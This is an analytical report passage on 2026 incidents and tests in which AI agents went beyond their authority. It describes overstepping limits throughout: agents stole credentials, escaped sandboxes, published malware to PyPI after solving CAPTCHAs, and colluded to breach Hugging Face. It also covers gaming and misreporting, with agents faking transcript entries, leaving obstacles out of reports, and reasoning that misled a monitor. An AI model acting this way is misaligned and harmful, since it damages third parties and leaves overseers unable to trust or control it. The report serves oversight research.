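OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the kind of rate that Irregular left out. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn and had a newer model regenerate that turn. Another model simulated the computer's responses, and an automated monitor graded the result. The requests came from people trying to get work done, and nobody had planted faults for the agent to find.

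GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026, received 34 flags from the monitor at the second-highest severity level, which covers actions a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. Neither received a flag at the highest level, which covers actions that form part of a wider misaligned plan.

Some of the flagged cases closely resemble the backup agent's behaviour. An employee asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Another employee wanted fake users added to a test workspace. When Astra couldn't get access the normal way, it wrote the users directly into the database through an administrative connection. Neither employee had asked for a bypass. A third case is less clear, because the employee had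 asked for an emergency deployment from unreviewed code and Astra rewrote the safeguard that prevented it.

Astra's rate is about one flag in 1,600 tasks, too rare for a small trial to detect reliably. Not all the flags are bypasses, since the same severity level also covers deleting data or uploading it to unapproved services. OpenAI also did not report how many tasks contained a barrier, so the share of barriers that Astra crossed could be far higher than one in 1,600. Regenerating only the last turn also misses anything an agent might have done earlier in the session.

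Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 9.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol, so it may have behaved well only because it suspected a test. But in tasks where neither model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer of the serious flags than Sol. Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, says OpenAI found that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did about as well on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, which can leave users with no reason to ask how the agent got past them.

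### Hacking tasks with a limit on the target

Agents that have been asked to hack can also exceed their authority by attacking something outside the exercise. OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024) describes an early example. During a capture-the-flag exercise, the machine that the model was supposed to attack failed to start. The model explored the network, found a management interface that a misconfiguration had left open, and used it to start a new copy of the target that would display the hidden text it had been asked to find. OpenAI considered this harmless troubleshooting, but also an example of a model gathering more access when its goal proved impossible. This single incident doesn't show how often models do this.

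In September 2026 AISI, the British institute behind the 32-step network attack, published a larger test of this behaviour. AISI gave models hard hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every response, so the models being tested could not reach any real system. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install.

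Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did, but AISI ran it on fewer tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, filters designed to block this kind of activity, were off, so the figures describe the model rather than the product customers use.

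These bypasses also occurred during an offensive task, but they go further than those in the Linux tests, where the whole machine was a permitted target. Astra often recognised that it was leaving the exercise. OpenAI reports that its reasoning considered the permitted scope in every run of a subset chosen as likely to provoke the behaviour. Eastern Eye adds that Astra sometimes judged an action out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

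Astra also tried to ask for permission 81 percent of the time, which neither older model ever did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and in some runs it took this as approval, even when it had recognised the reply as automated. Whoever sets a hacking exercise has no right to a stranger's software project and so could not have authorised the attack, even if "use your best judgement" is read as consent.

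AISI also varied the wording of its instructions, a comparison Irregular's study lacks. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 when AISI told Astra that anything not listed was out of scope. The starting rates, 12 and 52 percent, are so different that each result is best compared with its own baseline. In both sets, clearer instructions prevented most but not all of the attacks. The same may be true of office agents, but nobody has shown it.

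OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding compares AISI's findings with OpenAI's announcement that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. Both results can be correct if different situations lead each model to exceed its authorisation. One of OpenAI's tests places a vulnerable software registry on the internal network next to the permitted target, whereas AISI's simulated victims were open-source projects on the internet. A model that reliably leaves the registry alone may still attack the projects. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

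The largest doubt about AISI's figures is whether Astra believed the victims were real. Its reasoning often raised the possibility that it was in a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it had rightly concluded that nobody could be hurt, the 29.2 percent would be weak evidence of how it would behave on a live network. AISI is running further experiments to find out. A model can also wrongly conclude that nobody could be hurt. In four incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. AISI has also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one of its own exercises.

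## The case of Claude Mythos 5 and the PyPI registration checks

In early 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that was testing GPT-4 before its release, gave the model a task that involved getting past a CAPTCHA. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to ask for help. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker then solved the CAPTCHA. Researchers carried out the model's steps on the web because it couldn't operate a browser itself.

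This test became famous for the lie, but it adds little to the evidence on CAPTCHAs because a person solved the puzzle, as people at CAPTCHA farms do every day. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 encountered CAPTCHAs while registering for an account at PyPI, the public index programmers use to install most Python software. It got the account without human help and used it to publish malware.

### From a closed exercise to the open internet

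The model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise from Irregular, the company behind the MegaCorp experiments. Press accounts date the exercise to April 2026. The prompt instructed the model to break into a fictional company and stated that the model had no internet access, but did not specify which systems were in scope. A misconfiguration had left the model with internet access. As is usual in such tests, the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes with its released models.

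The model found instructions in the exercise's files for the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company to install it. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic was unsure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution but considered it plausible. Publishing the package would have harmed nobody if PyPI had been simulated.

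At its 81st action, the model wrote that the bot protection on PyPI's sign-up page "smells like the REAL internet". At its next action, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first account of the case, gives two of the model's reasons for believing this. The model didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, which were genuine, and it took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that somebody had staged them.

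The run lasted 1,881 actions, with no human messages in between. The table follows the timeline in the September assessment.

| Actions | What the model did |
|---|---|
| 30 | Reached the internet with credentials it had found in the exercise |
| 60–69 | Decided to publish a malicious package |
| 85–300 | Tried many email providers |
| 300–560 | Looked for a phone number and briefly for money |
| 1395–1450 | Published the package, which real systems installed |
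| 1456–1560 | Collected credentials and used them on a real company |
| 1685–1881 | Worked on a second malicious package |

This was a bypass under an offensive task, because people had told the model to hack something but had not mentioned PyPI or its CAPTCHA. Whoever ran the exercise could have opened a PyPI account themselves, but had no right to publish malware there or enter another company's database.

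### Puzzles, email addresses and phone numbers

To publish on PyPI, the model had to pass a CAPTCHA and confirm an email address. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the puzzles it faced included distorted characters to type out, sliders to drag, and sets of similar pictures in which one animal differed from the rest. It spent a long time on one set of crocodile pictures. According to a press account quoted in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026), the model went over the same images repeatedly and questioned its own conclusions.

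Besides its difficulties with the pictures, the model was slow to recognise that one CAPTCHA had opened in a new window, and it confused pop-up windows with the form for confirming an email address. Agents in the benchmarks similarly mistook other parts of a page for the puzzle's controls.

The email check requires a visitor to receive a message at a working address. Many providers offer free addresses, but some that the model tried required a phone number first. The July account makes clear that the number was for the email address, although El Destape's *Anthropic reveló la falla de sus agentes de IA rebeldes* gives the impression that PyPI itself required it.

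The model couldn't find a free phone number service, so it looked for a way to pay for one. It tried to use credentials for online payment processors and searched for cryptocurrency, but got no money. It never passed a phone check, and it didn't need to. PyPI accepted email addresses from providers whose domains it had not blocked, and the model found one that offered free disposable email addresses without asking for a phone number.

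Once it had an address, the model went back to PyPI and faced more CAPTCHAs. El Destape reports that this second round included a slider, and that the model eventually discovered it had been repeating checks after already getting what it wanted from them.

### Right answers that arrived too late

According to Inc. Russia, the model kept failing in the second round partly because it was so slow that its hCaptcha verification tokens expired before it submitted the sign-up form. The puzzles also had a time limit. In the account that Schneier quotes, the model spent so long reasoning about one of them that it had to start again.

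An agent is slow because it reasons before each action. Anthropic says each run in these incidents took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Over 1,881 actions, that averages 19 to 65 seconds per action. If a token lasts two minutes, as Google's do, an agent working at that pace has time for two to six actions after solving the puzzle, while a person who has already filled in the form needs one click.

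The error message made the problem hard to diagnose. Inc. Russia reports that the site returned "Error processing form", which does not distinguish a wrong answer from a late one. The model first treated its answers as the likely problem, then suggested that the test might be "broken by design". Some of those answers may well have been right. Looking at the pictures more carefully makes sense after a wrong answer, but it takes longer and makes the challenge more likely to expire.

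The model got its account once it realised what was happening and worked faster. It did not have to get better at reading the puzzles, so its earlier failures are a poor measure of how well it could read them. HLL allowed 20 minutes per puzzle, so it would not have revealed this problem with speed.

### How many pages, and how many minutes

Anthropic published the model's 1,022-page transcript, and news reports differ on how much of it concerns CAPTCHAs. Inc. Russia reports about 150 pages. El Destape reports hundreds and cites the data scientist Colin Fraser, who put the share at about 95 percent, which would be about 970 pages. Anthropic's assessment gives no count.

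In the timeline, the model took about 1,310 actions, or 70 percent of the total, between trying the first email provider and publishing the package. At least some of those actions involved email addresses, phone numbers and money. CAPTCHAs could therefore account for no more than about 80 percent of all actions, even if they took up all the work on the second package. Their share of pages could be higher, since the model may have written more per action when a puzzle confused it. But the 95 percent figure makes more sense if it covers the whole effort to register, while the 150 pages could cover only the puzzles.

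Accounts also differ on how long the package stayed online. In July, Anthropic said it was online for roughly one hour. The September assessment first gave about 90 minutes, which Inc. Russia repeats, but Anthropic corrected that figure to less than an hour on September 10.

In that time, the model published three versions of the package, and 15 systems outside the exercise installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which routinely install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. Nobody had published a package under that name before, so ordinary programmers had little reason to look for it. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials during the installation, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database. The model believed the scanners were scripted actors in the exercise.

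PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. The model was preparing another when its session timed out.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described this and two other incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. The harness is the software that runs the model during a test. The prompt had said there was no internet access, so the model "arguably reasonably" mistook real systems for simulated ones. Even so, Anthropic conceded that the lengths the model went to were not ideal behaviour.

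The July account relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, in which the model regularly called the internet a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements about them. Anthropic now identifies two faults in the model. One is biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action. The other is recklessness, which means continuing a task even when this could cause harm.

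To test for bias, Anthropic showed the output of each action in the incident, without context, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 percent of these outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real only three times, about 1 percent of the time.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each output looked real, whereas the model in the original run could ignore the question, and did so for 27 percent of its actions. The prompt had also told the model that it had no internet access, and anyone who believed this would somewhat discount later signs of the real internet. Even so, the model dismissed a lot of evidence by describing 72 percent of the outputs as part of the simulation.

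The change over time is harder to defend. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88 percent of its answers. The figure fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, even though the model had by then seen many more signs that the internet was real.

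The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not see (27 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent otherwise). When it admitted some risk, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model then withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7 percent of the time.

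Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, the tools showed an internal signal that the environment was real. The tools' output can be made up, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

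### Rerunning the transcript with different evidence

The model's explanations may be inaccurate, so Anthropic also tested how its behaviour responded to changes in the evidence. In a resampling experiment, researchers cut off the transcript at a chosen action, edit what the model has just seen, and let it continue from there many times. They compare its behaviour with its behaviour in reruns without the edit. A Claude model simulates the responses to any further actions.

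At action 67, just before the model committed to publishing the package, Anthropic inserted signs that the systems were real, such as genuine certificate information. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. This is the best evidence of recklessness in the assessment, because the model's behaviour did not change with its stated belief.

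The model's behavior changed when a line in the output unambiguously identified the host as a live machine on the public internet, not a replica. It never went on to upload the package by the original route, and in 22 percent of those reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

Anthropic then reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 55 percent of the time with one turn in between, and 40 percent with three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it contributed to the biased reasoning.

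The effect casts some doubt on Anthropic's view in July that the model would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had said which systems were in scope. The prompt came dozens of actions before the decision to publish and more than a thousand before the upload, and a reminder became less than half as effective within three turns. But instructions at the start of a task may have more influence than a message in the middle. AISI found that a clear statement of scope prevented most of GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outside targets.

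All the reruns start in the middle of a transcript, after the model has already left the exercise, so they partly measure its tendency to continue what it was doing. Anthropic used language models to grade most of the results, and says it trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates.

### How often newer models do the same

To find out how models behave from the start, Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. A language model acted as an automated auditor and simulated the environment. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model took any of several actions, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. A second test used ordinary programming tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it works.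 The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model misbehaved.

| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

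In the hacking exercise, which covered 150 runs, Mythos 5 caused severe harm more than twice as often as any other model. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had rates of about 30 percent, which Anthropic presents as an improvement. Those rates are lower than Mythos 5's but no lower than those of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so this test gives little reason to think the newest models are safer than those that came before Mythos 5.

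The sandbox results are more encouraging for the newer models. They are also more relevant to everyday use, because nobody had asked the models to hack anything. Anthropic says Mythos 5 was the most likely to try to leave the sandbox, but its chart shows a higher likelihood for Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic attaches several caveats to these figures. The auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear limits. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. A model that attacks only things it correctly recognises as fake is less worrying than these rates imply, but Mythos 5 had also claimed that its environment was simulated when it published on the real PyPI.

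Anthropic could not find a single cause in the model's training, but it did find a decision that it now calls a mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. Anthropic chose the other version because employees found it much more usable. At the time, the company also had weak evidence that the impossible tasks made the model lazy. In a later experiment, it resumed training from a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway, with more of these tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

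The model's reasoning could mislead automated supervisors too. Anthropic has a monitor that checks transcripts after the event for sabotage and unusual recklessness. Applied to this case, it flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because the model's references to a simulation led it to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

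So far, this diagnosis is Anthropic's assessment of its own product. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an evaluation organisation that grew out of the team that ran the GPT-4 test in 2023. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information with it. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides can extend it.

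### A barrier that delayed the model

News reports mostly treated the case as a small success for CAPTCHAs. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) said that they had stumped the model, and Fadilpašić's (2026) headline, *Anthropic reveals rogue AI agents hate CAPTCHAs, just like you*, made a similar point. According to El Destape, Fraser found that writing the malicious code was easy for the model compared with the time it spent on the CAPTCHAs.

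Schneier, a security expert, contrasts the model's struggles with unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra solved all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game of CAPTCHA-like puzzles, and concludes that it is hard to know what to believe. Both accounts could be true, because Astra is a newer model and a game does not need to check a visitor's network address or browser history, as a commercial CAPTCHA can.

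Reports that call the delay a victory for the CAPTCHA omit that the model eventually got through. Unlike GPT-4, it had no person to solve the puzzles, and it worked out on its own that its tokens were expiring. Whether the delay counts as success depends on what the CAPTCHA was supposed to prevent. A barrier that takes hours per account would greatly slow a spammer who needs thousands of accounts, at least until someone fixed the timing problem, but it would delay an attacker who needs only one account to publish a malicious package by just those few hours.

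A delay can also give people time to notice and stop an attack, but nobody was watching in this case. Anthropic began its review on July 23, about three months after the incident, and only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar one. Anthropic says real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped expose the problem sooner.

The case shows that a frontier model can pass PyPI's registration checks unaided, but one run can't show how often a model like Mythos 5 would do so. Anthropic found the case by searching for transcripts in which a model had reached the internet, first among about 141,000 runs and later among 481 million, and reports the ones in which a model broke into real systems. A model that gave up at the CAPTCHA would have had no account and no victims, so its run would not appear among the incidents.

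## Other real intrusions by AI agents in 2026

Besides the PyPI case, Anthropic found three others in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic began its search after OpenAI disclosed that agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In all these cases, people had given the models a hacking exercise, and the models ran without the usual cyber safeguards. During its investigation, OpenAI also found a smaller case from May that began with an ordinary task rather than a hacking exercise.

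| Case | Task given | Grade of autonomy | Barrier crossed | Fault used | Harm | Who established the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Hacking exercise | Offensive task | Administrator rights on a third party's machine | Password left in a file | Credentials taken, settings changed, one person's data read | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agent, May | Task that needed a missing protein file | Unrequested | Another user's Hugging Face account | Leaked credential | None reported | OpenAI |
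| Claude Opus 4.7 | Hacking exercise | Offensive task | A real company's application and database | Basic weaknesses, not specified | User records copied, an account deleted | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Hacking exercise | Offensive task | A real company's application and cloud accounts | Exposed credentials and a common type of software flaw | Files copied, remote-control script installed | Anthropic |
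| OpenAI agents, July | Hacking exercise | Offensive task | Hugging Face's internal servers | Leaked credentials and unknown vulnerabilities | Private code and data copied, credentials taken | OpenAI and Hugging Face, with METR on the agents' behaviour |

### A password in a file

The January case depended on excess access. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise when it accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the exercise impossible. Anthropic reports that the model recognised the problem and issued a command to end the task, but a misconfiguration in the test software stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times.

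In between, the model kept looking for the target, reached the internet through a path that should have been closed, and came across a third party's machine. A file on that machine contained a password that gave the model administrator access. The model then collected more credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to enter, and read one person's private information. It stopped only when it had used up its token allowance.

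Once the model was on the machine, it only had to try the password, a step that GPT-3.5-Turbo had missed in the tests by Happe and colleagues. It didn't need to find a new flaw. Anthropic doesn't explain how the model got onto the machine, so it is unclear whether the owner had left the machine open to anyone.

Unlike Mythos 5, this model never described its surroundings as simulated. It treated the machines as part of the exercise in 87 percent of its written reasoning steps and considered that they might belong to someone else in about 1 percent. At its 904th action, it noted that some of the machines could be random cloud machines, but seven actions later it was considering how to log in to one.

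Anthropic is less worried about this case than about the others, largely because the model tried to abort the task. That is a fair judgement of the model, but its attempts to abort did not help the machine's owner.

### Real companies mistaken for targets

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. It attacked the right target for about 1,800 actions without success, then searched for anything else that belonged to the company. A real company had nearly the same name, and its web application was on the public internet. The model downloaded email addresses and chat histories from it and deleted a user's account.

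In four separate runs of the exercise, the model attacked this company, recognised that the system was real and carried on. In its July account, Anthropic says its models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and access points that required no login, but it doesn't say which of these Opus 4.7 used to get in.

In reruns from key moments, Opus 4.7 acted against the company 69 percent of the time. This fell only to 67 percent when Anthropic inserted a record showing that the business had existed for years. A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 percent, and most of the remaining cases involved reading public pages or user data. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero. The percentages are consistent with 48 reruns per condition; if so, the true rate after such a note could still be as high as 7 percent. But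 the results show that this model's behaviour depended much more on whether it thought it had permission than on whether it thought the target was real.

The model had assumed that it had permission. It answered yes 75 percent of the time when asked whether it was authorised. But when asked who had authorised it, and whether that covered a real company's live system, it admitted every time that it had no such permission.

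After 24 hours, the test environment shut down the machine that Anthropic's internal research model was targeting. The model searched for the machine, ended up on the internet and scanned roughly 9,000 addresses. It classified the neighbouring systems as targets for other competitors and broke into some of them. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

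In July, Anthropic cautiously presented this as a sign that newer models respond better. The September assessment makes it look more like luck. Anthropic reran the transcript from the point where the model had recognised the company, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of reruns. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would still be attacking in half of such runs after about 120 actions, and it might never stop if the same reasoning kept it going each time.

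Anthropic got much better results when it instead added an instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every run from the point where the target had disappeared, the model quit within four turns. The early Opus 4.6 might also have stopped if its command to end the task had worked.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed the intrusion. They might never have learned of it without the search of old transcripts.

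### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

ExploitGym, the exercise in the OpenAI case, tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it on July 8, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Most of the later activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol.

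Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks in the exercise, OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved. These were 22 percent of all the tasks but 93 percent of the ones that agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but they found a way to leave messages on a server that supplied their software packages. They also used a previously unknown vulnerability in that server to reach the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

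The attack began on July 10, when an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The credentials gave access to ordinary users' accounts but not to the company's own servers. To reach the servers, the agents exploited flaws in how Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets. Early on July 11, one agent uploaded a dataset that made a server disclose some of its own credentials. That afternoon, another agent used a second flaw to run commands on a server.

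From there the agents moved through Hugging Face's systems using credentials they found along the way. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). They ran code on 41 servers in all and collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging.

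SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that exposed service credentials enabled most of the intrusion once the agents could run code. The sequence of events supports this. Hugging Face could hardly have patched flaws it didn't know about, but it could have limited what each server's account could reach. Limits of that kind would have been enough in the January case.

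The damage was small for an intrusion of this depth. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with hacking exercises. OpenAI says the agents also downloaded four private code repositories. They changed a private repository too and proposed the change for adoption, but it never reached a live system.

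The agents that attacked Hugging Face also broke into a customer's application on the cloud service Modal and used it as a base for the attack. Modal says its own platform remained secure. The agents also stored stolen credentials in an account at another service, which OpenAI does not name.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI describes the attack as cheating by agents that couldn't solve their tasks and went looking for the solutions. METR, which studied about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, concludes instead that they entered Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. It found that within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text that counts as proof of success. They didn't submit it because they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject an improperly obtained answer.

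As METR understands it, OpenAI had never included such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had. METR's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for agents that kept attacking after they had a usable answer. The benchmark files that the agents took from Hugging Face don't show which explanation is right, because they could help with either aim.

Both investigations found that the agents weren't trying to cause damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. But METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and were inclined to help their peers. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the message board took part, some perhaps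 only briefly.

METR's evidence has unusual weaknesses. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They could not question the main model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, though METR says the account mentions every important removal. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents under investigation had faked while testing ways to deceive the scoring program. All the fakes METR saw were small tests, but bigger ones would have been harder to find.

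### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents. On June 26, agents gained administrator rights on the package server. An alert the next day led staff to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On July 5, after agent activity had brought the server down, staff found the administrator accounts and other changes. They rebuilt the server, closed the flaw they had found and resumed the exercises on July 7. Agents reached the internet again on July 8 through a different flaw.

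Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed these signs and failed to act on them. "Missed" understates the failure in the case of the June alert, because staff saw the activity and linked it to the right exercise. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the messages between agents mattered.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the compromise, and the company announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on July 20.

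During the investigation at Hugging Face, staff tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial language models, but the models' safety filters rejected the material because it contained attack commands. Staff instead used GLM-5.2, a freely available model, on their own machines.

### Ordinary tasks in OpenAI's training

The May case involved less damage but more initiative from the agent. During training, an agent needed a protein database file that wasn't available. It had permission to use the internet, and after ordinary searches failed, it decided that the file might have come from Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that the agent then searched there using another user's publicly exposed credential. Nobody had asked it to hack anything, and it could have reported that the file was missing.

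Another training task more closely resembles the unrequested use of excess permissions. An agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a specified last-updated time, but the site offered no way to set that time. The agent explored its environment and found that its browser ran with full administrator rights. It used these to give itself the same rights, then changed the time. The agent did not break into anyone's system, but the steps would have been the same on a company computer with the same misconfiguration.

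The training process rewarded the agent for this. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that attacked Hugging Face and found that such probing had become more common as training went on. The reward may have taught the behaviour, though a model would also find more openings as it became more capable.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separates the two explanations better. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it could cheat on. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked simulated outside companies. Before this training, the same model did nothing as severe. The result supports the idea that rewarded shortcuts cause some of this behaviour, but Anthropic doesn't claim that they explain all of it.

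### Attacks that people direct

Criminals also use these abilities deliberately. The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* describes a campaign that Anthropic disrupted in July 2025. A criminal gave Claude standing instructions in a file and used it to analyse stolen data, decide which victims to prioritise, and write extortion notes. The criminal gained administrator access to victims' systems and demanded ransoms of up to $500,000 in Bitcoin, but nobody confirmed a payment.

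Claude did much of the work, but a person had chosen extortion as the goal. A provider can check instructions for that intention. That check would have revealed less in the Hugging Face case, because the instructions were for a legitimate exercise and did not mention Hugging Face.

On July 16, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but not which model it used. It suspected either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a free model that had none. It reported the incident to law enforcement. Schneier on Security asks why OpenAI has not faced charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and compares the incident to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped.

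### From cases to rates

These cases show that agents can break into real systems that nobody told them to attack, but the cases are a poor guide to how often this happens. Anthropic points out that hacking exercises favour persistence and working around obstacles, and that developers run these exercises many thousands of times.

In its first review, Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But that total covers every run in which a model could have reached the internet, even if it met no obstacle. The first review also missed the January case. The later, much larger scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and found no further cases as serious as the four already known.

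For OpenAI, 700 attackers among tens of thousands of agents would be about 1 to 4 percent. But the agents recruited one another and shared their discoveries, so the attack is closer to a single event than to 700 independent ones. Repeating the exercise might produce no attack or a larger one.

AISI's own exercise provides a more useful rate. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 percent of runs, with a margin of error from about 4 to 15 percent. According to Anthropic, the incident the institute reported involved Claude Mythos 5, again without cyber safeguards, and the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Closing the network connection would therefore not have been an option for that exercise.

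Models should attack infrastructure at lower rates in the products that customers use. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to do so during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions of its products. But those products also run far more tasks than a laboratory does, and a single agent working alone did the damage in each of the runs that Anthropic reported.

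The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log them systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the findings.

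## What the evidence implies for human verification

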